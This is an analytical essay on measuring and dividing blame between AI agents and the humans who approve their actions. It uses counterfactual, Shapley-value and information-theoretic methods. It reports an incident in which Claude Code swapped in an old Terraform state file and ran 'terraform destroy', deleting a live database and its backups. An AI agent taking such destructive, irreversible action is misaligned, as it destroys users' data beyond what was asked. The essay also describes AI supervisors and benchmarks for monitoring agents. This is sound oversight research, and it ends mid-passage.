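For eight pairs of tasks that students performed on a simulated reactor, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. Each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures, and every pair listed had failed together at least once, so the figures are probably too high. None of this work involved AI agents.

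An organisation could apply the same formula to its own approval process. If an approver misses 20% of seeded errors shown without an explanation, but misses 30 of the agent's 40 real errors, then *a* = (30 − 8)/(40 × 0.8), or 69%. That would suggest strong dependence, although the agent's errors might simply be harder to spot than the seeded ones. Showing the same seeded errors with and without an agent's explanation would distinguish between these possibilities.

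### What a clean record proves

Many agents will have no recorded harms at all, which doesn't mean that their error rate is zero. If each proposal has a chance *p* of ending in harm, the chance of no harm in *n* independent proposals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which this equals 0.05. For large *n*, that is very nearly

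*p* = 3/*n*.

After 1,000 proposals without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 333. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harm-free proposals. A trust framework might require a few incident-free weeks before promoting an agent, but those weeks provide little evidence about rare disasters.

The bound also applies to the agent and approver together. Dividing it by the approver's miss rate gives a bound for the agent alone. If the approver misses 75% of bad proposals, up to 0.4% of the agent's proposals could still be bad after 1,000 proposals without harm. With the strict approver, who misses 10%, up to 3% could be bad. A harm-free record is therefore much weaker evidence for letting the agent work alone when a careful person has been checking its proposals.

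### Telling two agents or two approvers apart

Comparing two parties takes larger records than most teams would expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each party needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. This gives the following sizes:

| Comparison | Cases needed for each |
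|---|---|
| Agents with 4% and 2% bad proposals | 1,140 proposals |
| Agents with 4% and 3% bad proposals | 5,300 proposals |
| Agents with 0.4% and 0.2% bad proposals | 11,700 proposals |
| Approvers who miss 75% and 50% | 55 bad proposals |
| Approvers who miss 75% and 65% | 330 bad proposals |

For the agents, someone must know whether each proposal was good or bad, including the blocked ones. Auditing only a sample of proposals would increase the required sample size. For the approvers, only bad proposals count toward the sample size. If 4% of an agent's proposals are bad, an approver would need to review about 1,400 proposals to see 55 bad ones and more than 8,000 to see 330, which is the practical reason for seeding bad proposals. Giving both agents the same tasks, or both approvers the same proposals, usually reduces the required sample size because neither can then do better just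 by getting easier cases.

All of these figures assume that cases are independent, but an agent's proposals often aren't. One misread instruction can produce twenty bad proposals in a single session, which is closer to one error than to twenty. Chatrath and colleagues therefore don't count repeated runs of the same task as new cases, and they group cases that share a patient or customer when calculating uncertainty. By that standard, 1,000 proposals from 40 sessions may provide little more information than 40 independent observations.

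## Tracing a single failure with counterfactuals

To find out who caused a particular loss, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Error rates measured over hundreds of proposals can't identify the cause of a single loss.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind an online course platform, with two and a half years of students' work. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). Claude Code was managing his servers through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of servers that already existed. He told the agent to delete the duplicates. Partway through, it said it would switch to the command `terraform destroy`, which would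 be "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop it.

In the meantime Grigorev had given the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live platform, so the command deleted the live platform and its backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the database a day later. Grigorev allowed the command by not objecting rather than by clicking a button at an approval gate, but the question of blame is the same.

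### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, the simplest counterfactual test of causation, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The database would have survived if either the agent had not proposed the command or Grigorev had said no. Both the proposal and the consent were therefore causes. The whole loss depended on each of them, which is the reasoning behind charging a failure in full to both parties.

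The but-for test also picks out many other causes. The database would probably have survived if Grigorev had copied the state file to his new laptop, switched on deletion protection, or followed the agent's advice to keep his new website on separate infrastructure. He chose to share the old setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) calls the setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. Grigorev himself blames his reliance on the agent, his untested backups and a database that was too easy to delete. The but-for test cannot rank these causes because it treats every necessary condition equally.

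With two approvers, the test can also find too few causes. Suppose either of them can release a command, and both approve a harmful deletion. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released it. By the but-for test, neither approval caused the deletion, so neither approver is blamed.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, developed a measure that handles such cases. It builds on a definition under which an act can be a cause even if the outcome didn't depend on it as things stood, provided that the outcome would have depended on it after some other facts changed. Further conditions rule out spurious causes. The degree of responsibility is then

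1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before one voter's choice matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

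At a gate with one approver, the agent and the approver each have a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't have to add up to 1 because they are not shares. If either of two approvers can release the command and both do, one approval must change before the outcome depends on the other, so each approver's responsibility is 1/2.

Responsibility ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over all the situations that the party considered possible before acting:

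blame = sum of Pr(*s*) × responsibility in *s*,

where Pr(*s*) is the probability the party gave to situation *s*. Suppose a list of live servers on the screen would convince a reader that a command is 95% likely to destroy live data, while a summary such as "remove the duplicate servers" suggests a 2% chance. Suppose also that any second approver misses 75% of bad proposals. If everyone approves and the database is lost, the first approver's scores are:

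| What the approver saw, and who else had to approve | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Full command and list of servers, sole approver | 1 | 0.95 |
| Misleading summary, sole approver | 1 | 0.02 |
| Full command and list, both approvers must accept | 1 | 0.71 |
| Full command and list, either approver can accept | 1/2 | 0.59 |

The agent's responsibility is 1 in every row. The approver who saw only the misleading summary caused the loss as fully as the one who saw the list, but had almost no reason to expect a loss.

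The formula works less well with two approvers. When both must accept, the approver's blame is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, because no harm follows if the colleague blocks the command. If the approver trusted the colleague to catch nine bad commands in ten, that blame would fall to about 0.10. The formula therefore assigns less blame to people who rely on a second check, even though pairs in Skitka's flight experiment followed wrong instructions about as often as individuals did. It would be fairer to use the colleague's actual miss rate than the approver's hopeful guess.

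When either approver can accept, each one's responsibility falls to 1/2 only because the other made the same mistake. With five such approvers it would fall to 1/5. The measure is useful for judging how fragile a system is, as Chockler and Halpern suggest, because any component with a responsibility of 1 could change the outcome alone. It makes little sense for an approver's record, because one person's error is no smaller when others repeat it.

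The result also depends on how the analyst describes the events. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. A model that ignores timing makes both throws causes, each with a responsibility of 1/2. If the model records that Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, if a command runs as soon as one person clicks, a second click a moment later causes nothing, however careless it was.

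Blame depends just as much on whose knowledge the analyst uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, their blame is zero relative to what they knew. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and relative to that knowledge the blame is high. For an approval gate, the analyst should use the lawyer's standard, because otherwise an approver who never opened the list of servers would have less blame than one who read it. If opening the list took five seconds and the word "destroy" was a good reason to do so, the approver who saw only the summary should have a blame of 0.95 instead of 0.02.

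Another example from the same paper fits rubber-stamping well. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, though none of them knows who. Only that marksman has a responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Now suppose an approver accepts 1,000 proposals unread, knowing that about 4% are bad. Given what the approver knew, each approval has a blame of about 0.04, including the 960 or so that turn out to be harmless. The approver is therefore to blame for routinely not reading proposals, regardless of which approvals cause damage.

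An analyst can do the same calculation for an agent by using the information available to it. Claude Code had unpacked the archive, so it could have read the file that listed the live platform, whereas Grigorev hadn't noticed the unpacking. By that standard the agent's blame is probably higher than his. But investigators have to supply the probabilities, and two of them could easily choose different ones. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, which is a weaker result than a numerical match. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that also considers how normal each event was, since this affects which causes people name. Neither version is enough to determine moral guilt, which Chockler and Halpern think also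 depends on a person's intentions and the alternatives they had.

### Comparing the outcome with a person working alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin designed a method specifically for people who work with AI, which they present in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In their setting, the AI decides by itself when it is confident and flags uncertain cases for a person to decide. For each bad outcome, the analyst asks whether it would also have happened if the person had made every decision alone. If so, the outcome is inevitable. If not, it is avoidable. The definitions assign responsibility as follows:

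| | AI flagged the case | AI did not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable: the person alone would also have erred | The person who decided | The AI and the designer of the flagging system |
| Avoidable: the person alone would have been right | The AI and the designer of the flagging system | The AI and the designer of the flagging system |

Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible for an unflagged error even when the person would have made it anyway. They think a responsible AI should always consider whether to ask for help.

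A test of the method on chest X-rays used a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. Of the 158 errors, two were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. The method therefore holds the "doctor" responsible for two errors and the AI and its designers for the other 156. The test leaves out automation bias, because the classifier standing in for the doctor receives only the image, not the AI's suggestion.

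At an approval gate, the agent flags every action, and a wrong suggestion can lead a person into an error. Suppose Grigorev would have deleted only the duplicates if he had done the cleanup by hand. Then the loss of the live database was avoidable, so under the definitions, the AI and the designer are responsible. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that flagging the case would have prevented the error. That justification fails here because the agent announced the command in advance and the error still happened.

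A better argument for the same result is that the agent introduced an error the person wouldn't have made. The radiologists described earlier also did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But this only shows that the agent contributed to the failure. An approver who had the list of servers on the screen and didn't read it could still be partly to blame.

The definitions also assign blame differently for the same conduct. Suppose an expert and a beginner each approve the same bad command without reading it. The AI is responsible in the expert's case, because the expert would have done the job correctly alone, but the beginner is responsible in the other, because they would have made the same mistake alone. An expert could therefore approve everything unread and seldom be responsible for an error. When someone uses an agent because they can't do the work themselves, it is hard to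 say what working alone would have meant.

The paper's conclusion also contradicts its definitions in the case that matters at an approval gate. The paper concludes that responsibility for an avoidable error depends on whether the AI asked for help, which would make the approver responsible for every flagged error, avoidable or not.

The standard suggested earlier, a careful approver with the same prompt and the same time, avoids these problems. It keeps the agent's proposal and changes only the approver, so it applies equally to the expert and the beginner.

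### Replaying the failure

All these methods rely on guesses about what would have happened. In software, investigators can sometimes find out by running the events again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well AI models diagnose an agent's mistakes. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A program checks whether the final records are exactly right.

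For each failed run, a model names one step and one replacement action. The system restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement, and then the original agent continues by itself. Because the agent might have recovered anyway on a second try, the system also runs a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action at the same step and lets it continue. The score, called causal repair, is

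causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo,

with five continuations of each kind. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. When a model replaced it with a corrected email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of those continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the placebo, so its score was −60.

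Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, so a useless diagnosis could have looked helpful if this placebo rate had not been subtracted.

Canale and Soulis used 62 failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The differences between models were too small to rank them.

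The researchers also tested whether models could prevent the failures as they happened. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed. On the 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor (+30.6) than as a diagnoser afterwards (+45.2). The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant gap.

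The drop seems to come from how GPT-6.1 Sol intervened. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action, and it tended to intervene early. The agent could still make its mistake afterward.

The live supervisor is in a similar position to an approver, but the supervisors in the study were AI models, and they could substitute a better action, while many approvers can only refuse. The study therefore doesn't measure how well people would do. It does give a reason to distrust an investigator who says the problem was obvious, because the investigator has seen the whole run and knows that it failed, and that advantage helped at least one model considerably.

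A successful repair also doesn't identify where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund could repair the run. Replay finds points where someone could have prevented the harm, and the approval of a bad proposal is usually one of them.

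Replay could still improve on the but-for test at an approval gate. The test treats a refusal as if it would have prevented the harm, but an agent may try another route after being refused. Suppose investigators replay the run with a refusal in place of the approval, and the agent still deletes the database in 30% of replays. If replays with the approval always end in deletion, refusing would have lowered the chance of losing the database by 70 percentage points, rather than the 100 implied by the but-for test.

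Such tests require investigators to restore the system to its exact earlier state, which is easier when the action changed a database than when it sent an email that a customer has already read. Investigators also can't reset the approver, because the person remembers what happened. They can only show the same prompt to other people and count how many refuse. The evidence for the method is also narrow so far, since it comes from one simulated shop and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

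### Naming the last step

Older tests of failure attribution use labels instead of replays. An annotator marks the decisive step in a failed run, and a model scores a point if it names the same step. This task is still difficult for models. In *CatchBench* (2026), the best of 11 models named the labelled step in 45% of failures, and newer models reached between 45% and 50%.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time in three groups of simulated customer-service runs from their own collection. In most of those runs the agent gave up before finishing, and by convention the label goes on the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Canale and Soulis overstate the reach of this finding when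 they say it holds on existing benchmarks.

On hand-built failures from Who&When, an older benchmark, always blaming the last step was right only 12% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On a subset of such cases, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. ReplayRCA reports a similar result. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

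*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the opposite convention and instructs a model to choose the earlier step whenever a later one only repeats or amplifies the same mistake. In Grigorev's case, choosing the last step would put the blame for the loss on his decision not to stop `terraform destroy`, while choosing the earliest would put it on the missing state file or on the shared setup that the agent had advised against.

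At an approval gate, a bias towards blaming the last step would consistently count against approvers, because approval is usually the last decision before the harm. An organisation could blame the approver every time while believing it was investigating each failure on its merits. A bias towards the earliest step would shift blame from the approver to the agent or whoever gave it vague instructions.

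Naagarajan and Streif correct for the bias by subtracting, from an investigator's accuracy, the accuracy of the best rule that ignores what happened in the run. If annotators blame the approver in 90% of an organisation's past failures, an automated investigator that agrees with them 92% of the time is only two points more accurate than a rule that always blames the approver. The labels in these benchmarks mark agents' steps, not human approvals, so nobody yet knows how strong the bias would be where humans approve agents' actions in practice.

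### Judging an approval after the harm

People who investigate failures are subject to hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once someone knows that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff found in experiments that telling people that a situation had a particular outcome made them rate that outcome as more likely, even when it was false. Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. However, researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

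Hindsight can raise the blame that Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns to an approver. The misleading summary gave the approver reason to see only a 2% chance of disaster, so their blame was 0.02. An investigator who knows that the database is gone might feel that the same summary should have suggested a 60% chance. Using that figure would multiply the approver's blame by 30, even though what the approver did and could see hasn't changed.

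Outcome bias is a separate problem, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five studies of medical decisions and gambles. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but still rated the same decision more favourably when it turned out well. The first study had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

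An approver who reads a prompt carefully and misses a hidden danger may therefore get a worse review than one who approves without reading and gets lucky. If the agent had left the old state file alone, Grigorev's decision not to stop the command would have looked like sensible delegation.

The best remedy is to judge an approval by what was on the screen at the time. The organisation has to save the exact prompt, any details the approver could have opened, how long the approver took and how many other prompts were waiting. Reviewers can then decide on the same prompt without knowing what happened next. The prompt was probably at fault if nine out of ten reviewers also approve it, and the approver probably was if nine out of ten block it.

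The reviewers should see the harmful proposal among many ordinary ones and have no more time than the approver had. People find far more errors when they are looking for them, as the browser game suggested, so reviewers who know they are examining an accident will set a standard that almost no working approver could meet. The review should also include some approvals that turned out well, because otherwise careless approvals will be found only when they do damage.

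Reviewers sometimes need to know more than what was on the screen. In the sentence Grigorev quotes, the agent named the command but not the servers it would delete. Reviewers would also need to know that he had recently changed computers and had just handed over an archive from the old one, since a careful engineer might have connected those facts and asked for a list. The outcome still matters for the agent's record, because the loss of the live platform proved that the proposal was bad.

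## Dividing blame across many failures

An organisation can ask what-if questions about its whole record as well as about a single loss. In the worked example, it would ask how many of the 30 harms would still have happened with a better agent, a better approver, or both. Dividing blame according to the answers, unlike using a fixed split, takes into account what each party did.

### The Shapley value at an approval gate

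The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint gains among its members. Applied to harms, the rule assigns each party the harms that would disappear when its conduct was corrected, if the parties were corrected one at a time. Each party's share depends on the order of correction, so the rule averages the shares over every possible order.

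With two parties there are only two orders. Let *v*(A) be the number of harms avoided by correcting only the agent, *v*(P) the number avoided by correcting only the approver, and *v*(AP) the number avoided by correcting both. Then

agent's charge = ½ × *v*(A) + ½ × [*v*(AP) − *v*(P)],

approver's charge = ½ × *v*(P) + ½ × [*v*(AP) − *v*(A)].

Suppose that correcting a party means making it perfect. A perfect agent would have made no bad proposals and a perfect approver would have blocked every bad one, so either correction alone would have prevented all 30 harms. Whichever party is corrected first is blamed for all 30 and the other for none. Averaging over the two orders gives 15 each, which provides a justification for the equal split in this case.

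If the strict approver takes over, only four harms occur, and the same calculation assigns two to each party. The number assigned to the agent falls by 87%, although its proposals haven't changed. The Shapley value divides the harms that happened, so as a measure of the agent's reliability it has the same weakness as the simpler rules that count only harms.

### Choosing the reference conduct

No real agent or approver is perfect. A more realistic calculation compares each party with a reference, such as a competent agent that makes 20 bad proposals in 1,000 and a careful approver who misses half of the bad ones. The expected harms are:

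| | Actual approver (misses 75%) | Reference approver (misses 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agent (40 bad proposals) | 30 | 20 |
| Reference agent (20 bad proposals) | 15 | 10 |

Correcting the agent alone avoids 15 harms, correcting the approver alone avoids 10, and correcting both avoids 20. The agent is blamed for 12.5 harms, the average of the 15 avoided by correcting it first and the 10 more avoided by correcting it after the approver. The approver is blamed for 7.5, the average of the 10 avoided by correcting the approver first and the 5 more avoided by doing so after the agent. The remaining 10 harms are blamed on neither, because a competent agent and a careful approver would have caused them too.

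When the number of harms equals the number of bad proposals times the miss rate, the formulas simplify. The agent's charge is the number of bad proposals it made above the reference, times the average of the actual and reference miss rates, or 20 × 62.5% = 12.5. The approver's charge is its miss rate above the reference, times the average of the actual and reference numbers of bad proposals, or 25% × 30 = 7.5.

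Changing the reference can reverse the verdict:

| Reference agent's bad proposals | Reference approver's miss rate | Agent's charge | Approver's charge | Uncharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 18.75 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 20 | 50% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 25% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The agent's supplier would prefer the last row, where 40 bad proposals in 1,000 count as normal. An organisation should therefore set the references before it knows the results, and base them on evidence. It could run competing agents on the same tasks, and show the same prompts to other approvers under the same time pressure.

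A party can also do better than its reference. The strict approver misses only 10% of bad proposals, so its charge is −12, a credit for 12 harms prevented. The agent's charge falls from 12.5 to 6, again without any change in its proposals.

An organisation deciding where to spend money should use the table of expected harms instead of the charges. A better agent would prevent 15 harms and a better approver would prevent 10, and the organisation can compare those benefits with the cost of each improvement. The charges of 12.5 and 7.5 are more useful for dividing a repair bill.

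### Why no method has every desirable property

Other rules divide the same harms differently. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five of them. In their setting, several parties make a series of decisions towards a shared goal, and the loss to be divided is the gap between the best result they could have achieved and the expected result of the way they behave. They considered several properties that a good rule might have, including four that turn out to conflict:

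- Efficiency: the charges add up to exactly the avoidable loss.
- Symmetry: two parties receive equal charges if correcting either would help equally, whichever others have already been corrected.
- Invariance: a party pays nothing if correcting it would never help.
- Performance monotonicity: a party's charge doesn't rise when it changes its conduct in a way that leaves the group at least as well off, with everyone else's conduct unchanged.

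Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can have all four properties. Their proof uses a small abstract game whose numbers, multiplied by 100, also fit an approval gate. Suppose the agent proposes a deletion that will destroy 200 valuable records, and the approver accepts it. Either of them could have prevented the whole loss, so symmetry and efficiency require that each be assigned 100 units of blame. Suppose instead that the agent destroys 110 records with a command that needs no approval. The approver could have done nothing, so invariance sets their blame at zero, and efficiency then requires that the agent be assigned all 110. The agent's blame therefore rises from 100 to 110 even though the loss falls from 200 records to 110.

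It is reasonable to assign the agent more blame for giving nobody a chance to stop it if the aim is to be fair about the past. But if the aim is to encourage less harmful conduct, the rule works against it, because an agent that minimised its blame would choose the larger deletion.

The Shapley value has the first three properties but lacks performance monotonicity. Marginal contribution, another of the five rules, has performance monotonicity but lacks efficiency. It charges each party for the harms that correcting that party alone would have avoided. With perfect references, it charges the agent and the approver 30 each, the same as charging both in full.

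Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a new rule, average participation, as a compromise. It considers every possible group of parties, divides the harm that each group could have avoided equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over the groups. For an agent and an approver who can both make a difference,

agent's charge = [*v*(A) + ½ × *v*(AP)] / 3.

This rule never assigns more blame than the avoidable loss, but it often assigns less. It satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the change in conduct doesn't affect who can make a difference. It still gives the right incentive in the example of the deleted records, where it assigns the agent 100 for the larger deletion and about 73 for the smaller one.

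Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the parties with the best possible conduct, but the arithmetic also works with the competent agent and careful approver. Together they would have avoided 20 harms:

| Rule | Agent's charge | Approver's charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Marginal contribution | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Average participation | 8.3 | 6.7 | 15 |

Marginal contribution fails in the same way as the but-for test when either of two approvers can release an action. If both approve all 30 harmful actions, it assigns 30 to the agent and none to either approver. The Shapley value assigns 20 to the agent and five to each approver, because correcting both approvers would have prevented all 30. Average participation assigns 10 to the agent and about 5.7 to each approver.

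The researchers found the same weakness in a simulation with four parties. When at least two parties had to change their behaviour to improve the result, marginal contribution assigned no blame to anyone. When any one of them could have fixed it alone, the blame assigned added up to more than the loss. With the Shapley value, the total blame always matched the loss.

### When one party can override the other

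Another simulation is closer to an approval gate. One party steers a figure across an eight-by-eight grid towards a goal, and a second party can override the first party's moves. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, an ordinary step loses 0.01, and stepping on a severe hazard loses 0.5. The first party sometimes underestimates the hazards. Each override replaces its move with the best available one but deducts 0.05 points.

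The overriding party plans its interventions using an estimate of how often the other party chooses well. It plans best when this estimate is correct, so a rule that rewards good performance should assign it the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value did not.

Half of the overriding party's Shapley charge depends on how well things would have gone if the other party had made no mistakes. In that case, every override would lose 0.05 and gain nothing, so the rule penalises overrides that were worthwhile given the other party's actual mistakes.

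The same thing can happen to an approver once the calculation includes false blocks. Suppose each harmful action costs $200 and each false block $10. Compare the original approver with a more cautious one who catches five more bad proposals but blocks 75 more good ones:

| | Original approver | More cautious approver |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals approved | 30 | 25 |
| Good proposals blocked | 20 | 95 |
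| Total loss | $6,200 | $5,950 |
| Approver's charge: Shapley value | $3,204 | $3,470 |
| Approver's charge: marginal contribution | $6,200 | $5,950 |
| Approver's charge: average participation | $3,100 | $2,975 |

The more cautious approver saves the company $250 but has a Shapley charge $266 higher. With a perfect agent, the approver would have had nothing to catch, and the extra blocks would have been a waste. An organisation that wants approvers to be suitably cautious with the agent they actually have shouldn't judge them by their Shapley charge.

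The simulated override is more powerful than most approvals because it supplies a correct move instead of only refusing a bad one. The two parties in the simulation also act at the same moment, whereas an approver sees the proposal first. But the flaw in the incentive comes from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these details.

These methods also assign blame based only on results, regardless of whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a car crash. One driver ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the collision, while the other was driving within the speed limit and would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged only by results, the law-abiding driver is more to blame. Similarly, an approver who skips a required review would receive no blame if the review couldn't have revealed the danger. The researchers therefore see their approach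 as a complement to judging people by their duties.

### Charging under uncertainty

Real records allow only estimates of how each party behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no one should receive more blame under uncertainty than full knowledge would justify. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An organisation can satisfy it by calculating a party's blame under every plausible account of the parties' behaviour and using the lowest figure.

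Suppose a test with seeded errors shows that the approver's miss rate is somewhere between 65% and 85%. Since 30 harms occurred, the agent made about 46 bad proposals if the miss rate is 65%, and about 35 if it is 85%. With the competent agent and the careful approver as references, the Shapley charges are:

| True miss rate | Agent's charge | Approver's charge |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
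| 85% | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Lowest plausible charge | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The total charged falls from 20 harms to 15.3, and the other 4.7 go uncharged because nobody can tell whose they are.

In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically assigned a party too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty. The cautious method never assigned too much, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the blame that would have been assigned with full knowledge, though the Shapley value distributed more of the loss. Under marginal contribution, even modest uncertainty reduced everyone's blame to zero.

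Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that blaming a party too little can encourage bad conduct. It also creates a problem if one of the parties keeps the records, because vaguer records would reduce that party's blame. An organisation could avoid this by giving the benefit of the doubt only to parties who don't control the evidence.

Later work has made the setting more realistic. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the same three researchers studied problems in which each party, like an approver, sees only part of the situation. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), aims to reduce the computation required. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)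 assigns responsibility to individual parties when the outcome depends partly on chance, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses similar methods to produce training signals for groups of language models.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) considers a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient together. It separates the effect an action has through others' later decisions from the effect it has by changing the situation itself. That distinction could be useful at an approval gate. A misleading description does harm by changing the approver's decision, while a destructive command does harm when it runs after approval. An organisation might fix the first problem by improving the approval prompt, but the second requires a better agent.

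### Measuring the approver's influence

Another approach ignores harm and asks how much the person influences what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the action finally taken, and *Y* is everything the automated system contributes, such as its data and its recommendation. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A certain result has zero bits, a fair coin toss has one, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has four. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left about the action once the system's contribution is known. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this uncertainty to the person, so the ratio is the share of the result that the system doesn't determine. It is zero if the person always does what the system indicates,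 and one if the person's choices are unrelated to the system's output.

Suppose an agent proposes 16 kinds of action equally often, and an approver who reads nothing approves 97% of them at random. If the outcome is defined as which action runs, or that none does, its entropy is 4.07 bits. Only 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain once the proposal is known, so the approver's share of the entropy is about 0.05. But if the analyst records only "approved" or "blocked", knowing the proposal doesn't help predict the outcome, and the approver's share is 1. The same behavior therefore counts as almost no influence or as complete control, depending on how the analyst defines the outcome.

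The share is also a poor measure of how good the decisions are. If bad proposals are spread evenly over the 16 kinds, a perfect approver, who blocks exactly the 4% that are bad, has a share of 0.06, hardly more than the random approver's.

The measure distinguishes approvers better when the outcome is "harm" or "no harm" and *Y* records whether the proposal was bad. In the worked example, the original approver then has a share of 0.17 and the strict approver has a share of 0.50. But the strict approver's share is higher because they prevent more harm, so treating the share as blame would penalise good work. Douer and Meyer call their measure causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal and moral responsibility.

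They use the model mainly to show that keeping a person "in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the person influences the outcome. In their example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and an operator with separate information makes the final decision. They measure each party's sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, as the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target. They assume a rational operator who knows how good the system is and wants the same results as its designers. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero, because the operator has full authority to refuse but seldom has a good reason to.

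If the system's designers weigh the possible errors very differently from the operator, the operator should rely less on the system, and the human share rises. An approver who cares more about lost data than the agent's developers do should therefore sometimes overrule the agent, even when its technical judgement is better than the approver's.

### Judging one decision

The human share is an average over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single event.

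One measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the probabilities the person should have reached from all the evidence with those supported by the system's evidence alone and by the person's own evidence alone. The closer the probabilities from all the evidence are to those from the person's own evidence, the higher the share. An approver whose only information is the agent's description has a share of zero.

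The other measure is how reasonable the choice was:

reasonableness = *e*^*U*(chosen) / *e*^*U*(best),

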